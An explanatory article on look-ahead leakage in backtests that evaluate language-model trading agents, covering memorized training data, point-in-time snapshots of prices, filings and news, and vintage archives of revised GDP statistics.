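# Testing language models on past financial decisions: point-in-time data and look-ahead leakage

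## How can a test on a past financial decision let in the future?

A backtest runs a decision method on past data and scores it against the outcomes that followed. Investors have long used backtests to try out trading rules before risking money on them. Researchers now use them to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make financial decisions. The evaluator picks a past day, called the decision date, and gives the model a snapshot of that day's prices, economic figures, company filings and news. The model then decides what to buy or sell. Because the outcome is already on record, the evaluator can score the decision at once.

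The outcome of a past decision already exists when the test runs, so the score measures judgement only if no information about that outcome affects the model's decision. Look-ahead leakage is any route by which information from after the decision date affects the decision. Finance has an older term, look-ahead bias, for the distortion this causes in the results.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by running a live test, which records decisions before the outcomes exist. But a live test takes as long as the period it covers, and each trading day happens only once. As Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a model released next year can never trade the days on which today's live rankings are based. Repetition matters because luck has a large effect on returns. In Wang's tests, the returns of two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2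 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. With a backtest, the evaluator can replay a year as often as the budget allows and, unlike in a live test, choose which market conditions to test. Wang replays the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026.

### One test from snapshot to score

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model inside a trading agent, a program that collects data into a prompt, gives it to the model and sends the model's orders to a simulated market. The agent starts with $100,000 in cash and may hold shares in any of 20 large American companies. The test covers 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025.

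At each market open, the program shows the model the opening prices, its current holdings, its recent trades and up to five news articles per company from the previous 48 hours. The model picks some companies and receives further figures on them, such as market value and dividends. It then chooses to increase, reduce or keep each holding. The simulator converts the dollar amounts into shares at the opening price, sends back any order that the account cannot cover, and moves on to the next day.

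At the end of June comes the score. The return is the change in the account's value divided by its starting value, so an account that grows from $100,000 to $101,900 has returned 1.9%. That is what the agent running on the Chinese model Kimi-K2 earned, averaged over three runs. On its own the number says little, since the whole market may have risen. Chen and colleagues therefore compare it with a passive portfolio that puts equal sums into all 20 companies on the first day and leaves them there, which returned 0.4%. Alpha is the return above that of a stated benchmark, here:

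1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5 percentage points

Some researchers define alpha more strictly. Wang first estimates how much of an agent's return came from holding the market as a whole, or from favouring small companies, growth companies or shares that had recently done well, and counts only the remainder as alpha. An agent can beat a simple benchmark and still have no alpha in this sense, so researchers have to state the benchmark alongside the figure.

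The other common score takes account of risk. The economist William Sharpe introduced it in 1966, and Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, gives the usual form: the average return, minus the return on a risk-free asset such as a short-term government bill, divided by the volatility (the standard deviation) of the portfolio's returns. Take a portfolio that earns 10% a year on average with a volatility of 12%, at a time when government bills pay 4%. Its Sharpe ratio is:

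(10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5

The ratio penalises upward and downward swings equally, and Kidd warns against using it where returns are lopsided. It is also very imprecise over the periods that tests of language models usually cover. Across 26 runs in Wang's benchmark, the 95% interval around a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, far larger than the 0.5 in the example. A high score over a few months is therefore weak evidence of skill, even in a test with no leakage.

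### A figure that arrives too early

The first kind of look-ahead leakage, input leakage, comes through the data, tools or notes that the evaluator supplies to the model. Suppose a data file lists a company's first-quarter profit in the row for 31 March, the last day of the quarter, although the company published the figure in late April. An evaluator who sets the decision date at 1 April and supplies every row up to that day gives the model a number that no outside investor had. Many files record only the period a figure describes (its reference time) and not the moment it could first be known (its availability time).

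A timing error of a few minutes can let the future into a test. American exchanges normally close at 16:00 New York time, and many companies release their results just afterwards. If the evaluator matches news to prices by calendar date, a headline from 16:05 is paired with a closing price set five minutes earlier. Wang measured the effect on data from 2026, using a fixed rule to buy for one day after a headline reported better results than expected or a raised outlook, and to bet on a fall after a disappointing headline. With headlines matched by date and trades priced from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade. With each headline held back until its publication time and the trade made at the next market open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

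Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per trade in the first version and lost 8.3 in the second. Both versions used the same rule and differed only in timing, so the gap could arise without a language model having memorized anything.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lists less obvious sources of input leakage: revised financial statements, corrected news articles, and summaries that an agent wrote after a trade and reused in a test of an earlier date. Designers often call these stored notes the agent's "memory", which can be confusing. The notes reach the model through its prompt, so an error in their dating is input leakage, and the evaluator can find it by reading the file.

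### An outcome in the training text

The second route, through the model's training, is harder to inspect. A developer trains a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, newspapers and web pages. After each round of predictions, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model no longer has access to the text, but its weights retain much of the content. As *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains, the training text often contains both an original financial news item and later articles about the market's reaction, so the model learns the event and the outcome together.

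Memory leakage is look-ahead leakage from information a model's weights retain from training. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's model Llama 2 the transcript of the video company Zoom's investor call of 5 September 2019 and asked what risks the company would face in 2020. Some of the risks it listed could have been known at the time, such as a webcam security flaw that had come to light that summer. But it also listed the COVID-19 pandemic, a phrase that did not exist at the time of the call and so could not have come from the transcript.

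The same answer also mentioned competition from other video services as more companies moved to remote work. This is more troubling for an evaluator, who can't tell from the sentence whether it came from articles about 2020 or is something a sharp analyst might have written in 2019. A buy or sell order provides even less evidence of whether the model used later information.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, use the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" to illustrate how this could lead to a trade. The headline is neither good nor bad news, but a model whose training text covered the poor results that followed may label it bad, and a backtest would count that label as a correct prediction.

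To judge whether this can happen in a given test, evaluators start with the model's stated cutoff, the date at which the developer says the training data end. OpenAI gives February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.2 3B. All six models in Wang's benchmark have stated cutoffs later than 2022, so the training data for any of them may include the outcomes of the 2020 and 2022 tests. Xu and colleagues note that the stated cutoff is the vendor's own statement and that nobody has independently verified it, so it is only a starting point.

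In *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026), an agent running on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded shares in five large technology companies from April to September 2021 and returned 39.13%. Holding the five stocks returned 25.32%, so the agent's alpha was 13.81 percentage points. But the model's stated knowledge cutoff is December 2023, more than two years after the test period ended. The alpha might reflect good decisions, remembered outcomes or luck, and we can't tell which from the return alone.

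### Why closing one route leaves the other open

Sarkar and Vafa offer a definition of look-ahead bias that helps here. In slightly simplified notation, they write the outcome of a forecast as:

*Y* = *μ*(*X*, *I*) + *ε*

*X* is the text the model receives, and *I* is the information available on the decision date. *μ* is the best forecast anyone could make from *X* and *I*. *ε* is the surprise, the part of the outcome nobody could have predicted. A forecast that uses only *X* and *I* has no systematic relation to *ε*. If a model's forecasts covary with *ε*, they contain information from outside *I*.

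Sarkar and Vafa apply this condition to training data, but it would also cover a spreadsheet figure that became available only after the decision date. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a suspicious score what to repair. In practice, nobody observes *ε* directly in a stock market, where a correct forecast may be skill or chance. The Zoom case is persuasive because no one in September 2019 could have named COVID-19.

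Checking a model's inputs for leakage cannot detect future information stored in its weights. Wang tests the inputs by replacing every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then confirming that everything shown to the model up to that day stays identical, byte for byte. The check is demanding, but it reuses the model's recorded replies and never runs the model again, so the result would be the same whether the model had learned nothing about the period or every closing price in it.

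A second study by the same author shows the future getting in through a model's training rather than its input data. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) tested agents ahead of 598 earnings announcements. An audit of the saved inputs found none published after the decision, so the data were clean by the usual standard. Wang then gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's stock symbol and the dates. It correctly called the direction of the share price's reaction for 59.2% of announcements before its stated cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The prompt contained no prices or news, so late data could not explain the higher accuracy before the cutoff.

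The gap of about six points could reflect market conditions as well as memory, because the announcements before and after the cutoff come from different markets. For example, a model that tended to answer "up" would score better in a period when more shares rose. Xu and colleagues caution that a drop in performance after the cutoff does not by itself show memorisation.

Conversely, a model trained only on text from before the decision date can still receive later information through the prompt. If the file lists first-quarter profit in the row for 31 March, the model will use that figure like any other number in the prompt, even though it dates from late April. An evaluator has to control both the prompt and the training data, and showing that one is free of later information doesn't show that the other is.

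### Look-ahead bias before language models

Finance researchers ran into the first of these problems when they began testing investment rules on computerised company accounts. Reinganum (1981) re-examined a reported gain of about 40% from ranking shares by how far their earnings departed from expectations. The earlier study had assumed the dates on which companies announced their earnings. Reinganum collected the actual dates, and the gain disappeared. The dates may not fully explain the difference, since he also used a different source of earnings data and a different period.

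Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, compared COMPUSTAT, a standard database of company accounts, with a database free of look-ahead bias and of the bias from selecting companies after the fact. Portfolios chosen from the two databases earned significantly different returns. When Banz and Breen tested the same hypothesis about accounts and share prices on each database, they reached different conclusions.

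The remedy in that period was better data, which solve most of the problem for a conventional statistical model. A researcher who fits such a model on figures up to 2018 and tests it on 2019 knows what it was trained on, because the researcher supplied all of it. Researchers had broadly the same knowledge of older methods for trading on news. Glasserman and Lin describe these as mostly relying on fixed word lists or on models that researchers could retrain as the test moved forward through time. A language model, however, has already been trained on text that the evaluator did not choose and usually cannot inspect. Glasserman and Lin judged in 2023 that retraining one for each successive test date was computationally infeasible.

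Researchers still use methods from the older setting. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems tested by having them act in a real or simulated market. For 50 of them, researchers reported developing the system on earlier data and testing it on later data. This split governs only the data the researcher handles, so it has no effect on the data the developer had already used to train the language model.

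In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) built a system of 44 agents that divides an institution's money among types of investment. They write that such systems "cannot be completely backtested", because the training text encodes market history. They do report how the mix their agents chose in March 2026 would have performed since 1996. Its worst fall would have been 25.6%, against 34.3% for a conventional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. As they stress, this is not a backtest, because the agents chose the mix after every crash in those thirty years had happened.

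## How is a snapshot of prices, company data and news built for a decision date?

An evaluator records each item's reference time (the date or period it describes) and its availability time (when an outside investor could first have known it). To keep later information out of the snapshot, the evaluator includes only items that were available by the decision date. The reference time doesn't affect this choice, but the model needs it to interpret the item.

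A snapshot for a decision on Apple shares at the close of trading on Wednesday 29 July 2020 should leave out the company's results for the quarter ended 27 June, because they were not published until the next day. Apple (2020) then announced that revenue had risen 11% to $59.7 billion and earnings per share 18% to $2.58, and that it would split its shares 4-for-1. On Friday the share price rose 10.47% to $425.04 (MacDailyNews, 2020). Including the results in Wednesday's snapshot would have given the model very profitable information that had not yet been published.

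The table applies the rule to several items that an evaluator might consider. All times are New York time.

| Item | Reference time | Availability time | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's results for the quarter to March | 28 March | 30 April, 16:30 | Yes |
| Federal Reserve decision to keep interest rates near zero | 29 July | 29 July, 14:00 | Yes |
| Apple's closing price | 29 July, 16:00 | 29 July, just after 16:00 | Only if the order goes in later |
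| Apple's results for the quarter to June | 27 June | 30 July, about 16:30 | No |
| Number of Apple shares on 17 July | 17 July | 30 July, 19:29 at the earliest | No |
| Closing price of 29 July, adjusted for the split | 29 July | 30 July at the earliest | No |

Economic statistics also need a record of their vintage, because agencies revise them after publication.

### Share prices

Apple closed at $380.16 on 29 July 2020. Most price databases now show about $95 or less for that day, a price at which nobody could have bought the shares. The split turned each old share into four, so database providers divide all earlier prices by four:

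380.16 / 4 = 95.04

Without the adjustment, a chart would show Apple losing about three-quarters of its value overnight when the split took effect, although shareholders lost nothing. But a price of $95.04 in a snapshot for 29 July contains information from the next day. A model could infer the split from that price if it has learned roughly what Apple shares cost in 2020, or if it finds a news story in the same snapshot quoting a price near $380.

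Adjusted prices can also distort a test when nobody infers anything from them. Companies usually split their shares after a long rise, so a very low adjusted price often belongs to a company whose shares went on to do well. Runestone Academy's *Monte Carlo Simulations*, a programming lesson, uses a file of Apple prices in which the close on 1 December 2006 is $91.32 and the adjusted close is $13.05, because of a 7-for-1 split in 2014. Adjusting for the 4-for-1 split in 2020 as well gives $3.26. A rule that favours cheap shares would pick Apple at $3.26, but the price is that low only because the shares later rose so far that the company split them twice.

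The same file also has adjusted opening prices but unadjusted closing prices, so on that December day Apple appears to open at $13.11 and close at $91.32. A program that bought at the open and sold at the close would record a sevenfold gain in one day.

Many providers also lower earlier prices slightly for each later dividend, so that the change in the adjusted price reflects an investor's total return. StatMuse's *apple price chart by month 2020* gives Apple's closing price for July 2020 as $103.43. The quoted price of $425.04 divided by four is $106.26, and the 2.7% gap probably reflects dividends that Apple has paid since. The same adjustments would make the close on 29 July about $92.51. That figure falls slightly with every new dividend, so two evaluators who download the series a year apart may give their models different prices for the same day.

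Labels do not always make clear whether prices have been adjusted. TerraForm's *Historical Price Lookup*, a page of past share prices from an American power company, has a column for the split adjustment factor, which is 1:1 on every day of one week in July 2020. According to a note under the table, the prices may also include adjustments for later dividends, so an evaluator who checked only that column would assume they were the prices quoted at the time.

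The usual solution is to store quoted prices and splits separately, and to adjust only for splits that had taken effect by the decision date. For a decision on day *t*, the price of an earlier day *s* is then:

price shown = quoted price on day *s* / product of the split ratios that took effect after *s* and no later than *t*

OCC (2020), the clearing house for American share options, confirmed in a notice to its members that Apple shareholders on record on 24 August would receive the new shares from the split on 28 August, and that trading at the new price level would begin on 31 August. A snapshot for 29 July should therefore give that day's price as $380.16, but a snapshot for 1 September should give it as $95.04, because prices are by then on the new scale. Snapshots for dates between the announcement and 31 August should contain the quoted price and the news of the coming split.

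The program that scores the decision needs adjusted prices. If it compared the quoted prices of 29 July and the end of August, it would record a loss of about two-thirds for a shareholder who had gained about 36%. Adjusting for later events is safe here because scoring requires the outcome and the model never sees the scoring program's data.

Evaluators should also avoid copying prices from the press. Fortune (2020) gave Apple's close on 29 July as $380.26, ten cents too high. That error would hardly change a decision, but nobody can tell in advance how large the error in a newspaper figure will be.

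### Company accounts

Apple's results for the June 2020 quarter have at least four dates. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) index page for the quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2020), lists a period of report of 27 June, an acceptance time of 19:29:09 on 30 July and a filing date of 31 July. Apple had issued its press release about three hours before the SEC accepted the report. MacDailyNews' *4 things to watch during Apple's earnings report on Thursday* (2020) had told readers to expect the release at around 16:30.

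A database that sorts accounts by period of report would include these results in the snapshot for 29 July. Using any of the three later dates would exclude them, but the choice among those dates matters for decisions made soon afterwards. An evaluator who used the filing date would withhold the results until Friday, although investors were trading on them on Thursday evening.

The SEC normally gives a filing that arrives after 17:30 the date of the next business day. Apple's report for the same quarter a year earlier arrived at 16:31:53, and the SEC's *Form 10-Q* (2019) page gives it that day's date. The acceptance time is more exact, but the SEC's system may not release an evening filing to the public until the next morning. A cautious evaluator takes the headline figures from the press release and treats everything that appears only in the full report as available the next morning.

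The same date field can mean different things on different forms. Apple had sent its previous results to the SEC on a form for current events, and the SEC's *Form 8-K* (2020) page shows that the SEC accepted them on 30 April at 16:30:41. The page also gives the period of report as 30 April, the day of the announcement, rather than 28 March, when the quarter ended. One of the attached data files has 28 April in its name, so a program that took dates from file names would make the results available two days before Apple released them.

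Those April results were the newest an outside investor had on 29 July, so the snapshot should show revenue of $58.3 billion for the quarter to March.

Researchers who lack publication dates sometimes assume that results come out a fixed number of days after each quarter ends. For Apple in 2020, a 30-day delay would make the June results available on 27 July, three days before the company published them and in time to affect the decision on the 29th. A 45-day delay would make them available on 11 August, so in early August the snapshot would include a share price that had jumped by a tenth but nothing to explain it. Companies report at different speeds, so any single delay will be too short for some and too long for others.

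Figures from different sources can also be inconsistent within one snapshot. Apple's *10 Q Q3 2020 (As Filed)* gives the number of shares as 4,275,634,000 on 17 July. Multiplying this by the quoted price of 29 July values the company at about $1.63 trillion. Using the split-adjusted price instead gives $406 billion, a quarter of the real market value, which makes the stock look cheap. The same problem affects earnings per share, because $2.58 before the split corresponds to about $0.65 after it.

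The share count should not be in the snapshot, because it describes 17 July but Apple did not publish it until 30 July. In a preview on 28 July, the trading company IG (2020) valued Apple at $1.64 trillion, at a price of $379.24 per share. Those figures imply about 4.32 billion shares, so IG was apparently still using an older count. That count was out of date because Apple had since bought back some of its shares, but it is the correct one for this decision.

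Descriptions of companies need availability times too, which evaluators tend to forget. Xu and colleagues give the example of MarketSenseAI, a system for choosing shares. Its designers updated the accounts only as quarterly reports came out, and judged each month-end decision on the following month. But the system also used descriptions of companies and sectors to compare companies with their peers, and the designers did not state when those descriptions became available. A description written today may mention a merger, a new business or a change of name that came years after the decision date.

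### News

News has the same two times, but a web page can also change after publication. Fox Business' *Tech leads stocks higher as CEOs testify* is a market report from 29 July 2020 that covers the Federal Reserve's decision and Apple chief executive Tim Cook's appearance at a congressional hearing. The page also has tables of share prices that update automatically, so a copy stored in January 2026 shows 2026 prices beside the 2020 text. Using that copy in a snapshot for the evening of the report would leak the later prices.

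In that copy Apple's price is $258.21. A model that also had the quoted price of $380.16 might conclude the shares were going to fall by a third, although they had risen by 172% when adjusted for the split. The tables contain other traces of the later date. FB, Facebook's symbol in 2020, is now listed under the name of an investment fund, and General Electric is listed as GE Aerospace.

A web page can gain later text even if its publisher doesn't edit the article. Apple (2020) also distributed its results through the press release service Business Wire. A copy of the Business Wire page stored in October 2026 lists recent company news below the release, including the launch of a foldable iPhone in September. A filter that checked only the date at the top of the page would let this later news through. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping only the body of the article.

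That does not help when an editor changes the article's body. The technology site AppleInsider published a preview of Apple's results that survives in at least two versions under the same headline. The IPS News copy, *What to expect from Apple’s Q3 2020 earnings report on July 30* (2020), gives the time of the announcement as "at the end of July". AppleInsider's own copy, *What to expect from Apple's Q3 2020 earnings report on July 30* (2020), gives it as "later today". This edit does not reveal the results. But if an editor had added on Thursday evening that Apple had beaten expectations, an archive that stored the newest text with the original date would have given that result to a model deciding on Wednesday.

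A copy of a page captured before the decision date proves that its text existed by then, but the text in a later copy may have changed since that date, even if the page shows an earlier one.

Time zones cause errors of up to a day. Apple's results came out on Thursday afternoon in New York, when it was already Friday morning in Sydney and Delhi. Apple's Australian news page dates the release 31 July, but its Indian page dates it 30 July, so an evaluator cannot correct the dates on all of the company's sites with one rule. The safe method is to find the exact time of release and store it in a single time zone, usually Coordinated Universal Time, with the exchange's opening hours stored in the same zone.

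Embargoes are another cause of early dates. Companies, statistical agencies and journals often give documents to reporters on the condition that nobody publishes them before a set time. The document, or a reporter's draft about it, may therefore have a creation date hours or days before its availability time, which is when the embargo ends and the public can read it.

News archives often record only the date of an article. An article dated 29 July could have appeared at 9 a.m., before the market closed, or at 9 p.m., after it closed. Cautious evaluators assume it appeared at the end of the day and exclude it from a decision made that afternoon.

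### The list of eligible assets

Someone must first decide which shares the model can choose from. If the list contains only companies that still exist today, it leaves out every company that failed or disappeared after the decision date. This omission, called survivorship bias, prevents the model from making the mistake of buying a company that later went bankrupt.

The Fox Business page shows how this can happen unintentionally. The 2020 article reports that Spirit Airlines was preparing to warn up to 30% of its workers of possible furloughs. The 2026 copy shows "no data available" beside the old symbols for Spirit and the meal-kit company Blue Apron. A program that builds its price file from current symbols and skips any that return nothing would drop both companies, including Spirit, which filed for bankruptcy in 2024. The same program would find data for FB, but it would trade an investment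 fund in place of Facebook. Research databases avoid this by giving each security a permanent identifier that is never reassigned.

Companies also leave the market when they are acquired. TerraForm's price table stops at 30 July 2020 because Brookfield Renewable completed its takeover the next day. An investor could still have bought TerraForm shares on the 29th, so they belong on the list for that date. The scorer then needs a rule for what the holder received when the shares ceased to exist.

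Using a current list of companies adds a further distortion. Suppose the evaluator offers the model every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but uses today's list of members. That list would include Tesla, which joined on 21 December 2020, after its share price had more than doubled since the end of July. Companies usually enter such an index after they have grown, so a later list is partly a list of shares that rose. For the Apple example, the evaluator needs the list of members as of 29 July 2020, which excludes Tesla and includes companies that have since dropped out.

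Designers of language-model agents have made similar mistakes in their own selection rules. In FinCon, a system in which several agents manage a portfolio, a company could enter the pool only if it had more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known on the first day of the test how much news a company would attract during the rest of it. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated the effect on FinCon's returns. Even the direction of the effect is unclear, because a company can attract heavy coverage by collapsing as well as by succeeding. The rule does tend to exclude companies that vanished early in the test, since they had less time to reach 800 articles.

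The CryptoTrade paper, which describes an agent that trades cryptocurrencies, justifies its choice of coins by their large market values, but takes those values from a date after its main tests. This probably favors coins whose prices rose during the tests, because a coin's market value is its price multiplied by the number of coins in circulation. The same famous coins might well have been chosen before the tests, and a ranking from that time would have shown whether they ranked near the top.

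As the test moves forward, the trading system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) repeatedly selects the shares available for trading by how heavily investors had traded them up to that point. A rule like this uses no later information, provided that the database also contains the companies that later disappeared.

A short fixed list of companies is acceptable for a narrower test, such as how a model would have traded five named companies, if they are chosen using only information from before the test period and the conclusion is limited to those five. Choosing them before running the program is not enough, because a choice made in 2026 for a test of 2020 can still draw on later information. Test dates also need to be chosen without hindsight. Picking 29 July 2020 to test a model on Apple because the shares are known to have jumped two days later fails this requirement.

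Published practice is hard to judge because reviewers apply different standards. Xia and colleagues counted 48 of the 80 trading systems they reviewed as controlling for survivorship. Xu and colleagues looked for reconstructed membership lists and for the treatment of companies that left, and found neither in the backtests they reviewed.

### From decision to completed trade

The last step is to set the sequence of events. The model receives data, makes a decision and sends an order, and the order then gets a price, called the fill. A simulation can put all of this in one spreadsheet row, which makes it easy to give the model a price it could not have had.

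Tests commonly use the closing price to make a decision and then assume a trade at that same price. For Apple, which is listed on Nasdaq, an auction at 16:00 sets the official close, and orders for the auction must arrive some minutes earlier. By the time anyone knows that the closing price is $380.16, it is too late to buy at that price. Xu and colleagues therefore require evaluators to state a rule for placing orders that a trader could have followed.

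For the Apple decision, there are two simple ways to do this. The evaluator can end the snapshot at, say, 15:45 on Wednesday, leave out the closing price and send the order to the closing auction, where the model buys at $380.16. Or the evaluator can include Wednesday's closing price and have the model buy at Thursday's close of $384.76, which was still before the results (Pressman, 2020, *Apple stock heads for all-time high after earnings smash Wall Street expectations*). By Friday's close, the first purchase would have gained 11.8% and the second 10.5%. Both scores are legitimate, but a test that includes Wednesday's close in the snapshot and still buys at $380.16 is flawed, because the model sees the closing price before placing an order that had to be sent before the close.

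A larger error can occur on Thursday itself. A daily file has one row for 30 July, and both the closing price and the results belong to that date. If the model reads the results and buys at that day's close, it pays $384.76 and gains 10.5% by Friday. But the results came out half an hour after the close, and Pressman reported that the price had jumped to more than $400 in evening trading. A buyer at that price would have gained at most about 6%.

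Gencay builds a delay into the trading engine. A signal for day *t* may use prices through day *t*, and the resulting position begins on day *t* + 1. For outside events such as company announcements, a separate check rejects any strategy that doesn't account for a publication delay. The language model assembles strategies from an approved list of calculations, none of which can read a later price, and writes no code itself. Gencay considers an instruction to "avoid look-ahead bias" a weak safeguard, because a strategy can still use future data if the program makes it available.

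One of Gencay's experiments shows why these controls have to be in place before the test runs. He planted a strategy that deliberately read future prices, and it reached a Sharpe ratio of 35, where 1 would normally count as good over a long period. The strategy also passed two standard statistical checks for backtests that look good only because somebody tried many strategies and kept the best. Those checks are designed to detect lucky results, and a strategy that reads future prices does not depend on luck. A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make anyone suspicious, but a smaller leak could produce a believable score and pass just as easily.

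An agent's notes also need availability times. The agent can use a lesson from Apple's jump on 31 July 2020 in August, but that lesson leaks future information if the evaluator later replays July with the notes still in place.

### What a strict snapshot leaves out

A snapshot could satisfy every rule above and still give the model very little to work with. For example, a snapshot for 29 July with only past prices and the accounts to March would contain no later information, but it would omit most of what investors were thinking about that afternoon.

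They knew that Apple would report the next day. IG had published the date on the 28th, along with an average analyst price target of $365.65, which was below the current share price. They also knew that Apple had declined to give its own forecast, for the first time in more than two decades, because of the pandemic. AppleInsider put analysts' average revenue forecast at $51.47 billion, but actual revenue was 16% higher.

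The snapshot needs the earnings forecast as much as the result, since a share price already reflects what investors expect. Without the forecast, a model cannot assess whether investors paying $380.16 expect a good quarter or a bad one. The reporting date also affects the decision. Someone who knows that results are a day away may sell part of a holding to limit the risk, which could be sensible even though the price then rose. If a model keeps the full holding because the snapshot omitted the date, its profit is not evidence of good judgement.

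Strict rules can exclude information that was already public. Fortune's preview reported that a Goldman Sachs analyst had called the rise in Apple's shares "unsustainable" and expected a price of $299 within a year. The article quotes Wednesday's closing price, so it came out after the decision and must be excluded. The analyst's opinion may well be older, so the evaluator should look for a document from before the decision that contains it, and leave the opinion out only if there is none.

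The same applies to items with a date but no time. Treating everything from 29 July as unavailable until midnight would exclude the Federal Reserve's decision, which investors had known for two hours when the market closed. It is worth looking up the time of such a major event, but this isn't practical for thousands of minor articles, so the evaluator has to accept either some leakage or some missing news.

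An evaluator can measure how much this choice matters by running the test with and without the doubtful items. If the model's decisions are nearly the same, the uncertainty about those items is harmless. If the score falls without them, the model may have lost either an unfair advantage or information that any investor would have had. The evaluator has to trace the items that made the difference to find out which.

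## Why do revised economic statistics leak, and how do dated versions prevent it?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces, less the goods and services used up in producing it. Statisticians calculate it from surveys, tax returns and government accounts, many of which arrive long after the first figure is due, so they publish an early estimate and revise it for years. If an evaluator takes the figure from today's database, the model gets a number that nobody had on the decision date.

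The second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the American economy, is an example. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first estimate of GDP for the quarter at 8:30 on 30 July, the morning after the decision date in the Apple example. According to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020), real GDP, which leaves out the effect of price changes, fell at an annual rate of 32.9%. An annual rate is the change that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output in the quarter itself fell by about 9.5%.

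BEA published two more estimates within the next nine weeks, in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) and *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020). The current figure is in *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a data table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Estimate | Growth in Q2 2020, annual rate | Main reason for the change |
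|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2020 | −32.9% | First estimate |
| 27 August 2020 | −31.7% | Inventories and consumer spending fell less than BEA first estimated |
| 30 September 2020 | −31.4% | Higher consumer spending on services |
| Current | −28.0% | Later annual updates |

BEA's September 2025 annual update (BEA, 2025) went back to the first quarter of 2020, so the second quarter of 2020 was still open to revision five years later. The next annual update (BEA, 2026) went back only to the start of 2021 and left the second-quarter figure of −28.0% unchanged.

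New source data explain only some of these changes. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists added tax data for 2023 and new methods for removing price changes from spending on legal services and software. BEA also recalculates the seasonal factors it uses to remove regular seasonal patterns from the figures. The figure for a past quarter can therefore change without any new data about that quarter.

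The data available to a model deciding on 29 July 2020 would have included forecasts of second-quarter GDP but no official figure. First-quarter GDP growth was then reported as −5.0%, and is now reported as −5.2%. Gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up what people and companies earned, was reported to have fallen at a rate of 4.4% in the first quarter. The next morning BEA changed that to 2.5%, mainly because of new data on wages, and in the same release revised GDP figures going back to 2015.

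### How the later figure gets in

The St. Louis Fed's table dates each quarter by its first day, so the second quarter of 2020 is dated 1 April and the third is dated 1 July. A program that keeps every row dated on or before 29 July would keep both. The model would then get the second quarter's −28.0% a day before the first estimate came out. It would also get the third quarter's growth of 34.9%, although that quarter had two months left to run and BEA had scheduled its first estimate for 29 October. That growth is the fastest in a table that starts in 1947, and knowing in July that it was coming would have been very valuable to an investor.

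Even when a statistic is dated correctly, its value may be a later revision. A snapshot for 31 July should give second-quarter growth as −32.9%, the figure investors saw at the time. If the evaluator takes the value from today's table instead, the model is given a fall 4.9 percentage points smaller.

The pandemic made this revision unusually large, but ordinary revisions are also substantial. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites Croushore (2011), who found that revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point in size. It also cites Ghysels and colleagues (2018), who found that economic figures predicted bond returns much less well when they used the values available at the time instead of revised ones. A backtest on revised data can therefore show a profitable pattern that no investor could have traded on.

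### Archives of past vintages

To avoid this, evaluators use archives that keep every vintage, or dated version, of a series. The St. Louis Fed's free database, FRED, holds the latest values, and since 2006 the bank has also run ALFRED, an archive of the earlier ones. The *ALFRED* help page gives the example of the unemployment rate for January 1990, which was first published as 5.3% and wasn't revised to 5.4% until March 1996.

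A program can request one vintage by giving the name of the series and the date. For GDP growth as it stood on 29 July 2020, the settings are:

`series_id = A191RL1Q225SBEA`
`realtime_start = 2020-07-29`
`realtime_end = 2020-07-29`

The last row of the result should show −5.0% for the first quarter of 2020. With both dates set to 30 July, the result should also show −32.9% for the second quarter. The dates have no time of day, so a decision made at 8:00 on 30 July, half an hour before the release, should be tested with the vintage of 29 July.

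According to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED*, the two services share the same web addresses, and the default date is today. A program that leaves out the dates therefore receives revised figures.

Another easy mistake is to use the option, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Download Data Help*, for initial releases only. This option gives the first estimate of every quarter, whereas an analyst in July 2020 had a first, second or third estimate for the latest quarter and much-revised figures for older ones. A snapshot should contain that mixture, so it should be one whole vintage.

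Growth rates should also use levels from a single vintage. In 2020 BEA reported real GDP in 2012 prices, and it now uses 2017 prices. Dividing a level from one of these vintages by a level from the other would mix real growth with the change of base year.

A correct vintage may contain mistakes. The St. Louis Fed's *What can ALFRED do for you?* describes a 300% spike in an index of economic policy uncertainty, published on 6 January 2021 and corrected the next day. A snapshot for the 6th should include the spike, because that is what people saw.

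The Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists is an older archive with fewer series. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses its monthly vintages, one for each forecast date, to test models that read central-bank documents. The paper dates each vintage to the last day of its month, by which time everything in it was certainly public. With monthly vintages, the safe choice for a mid-month decision is the previous month's vintage.

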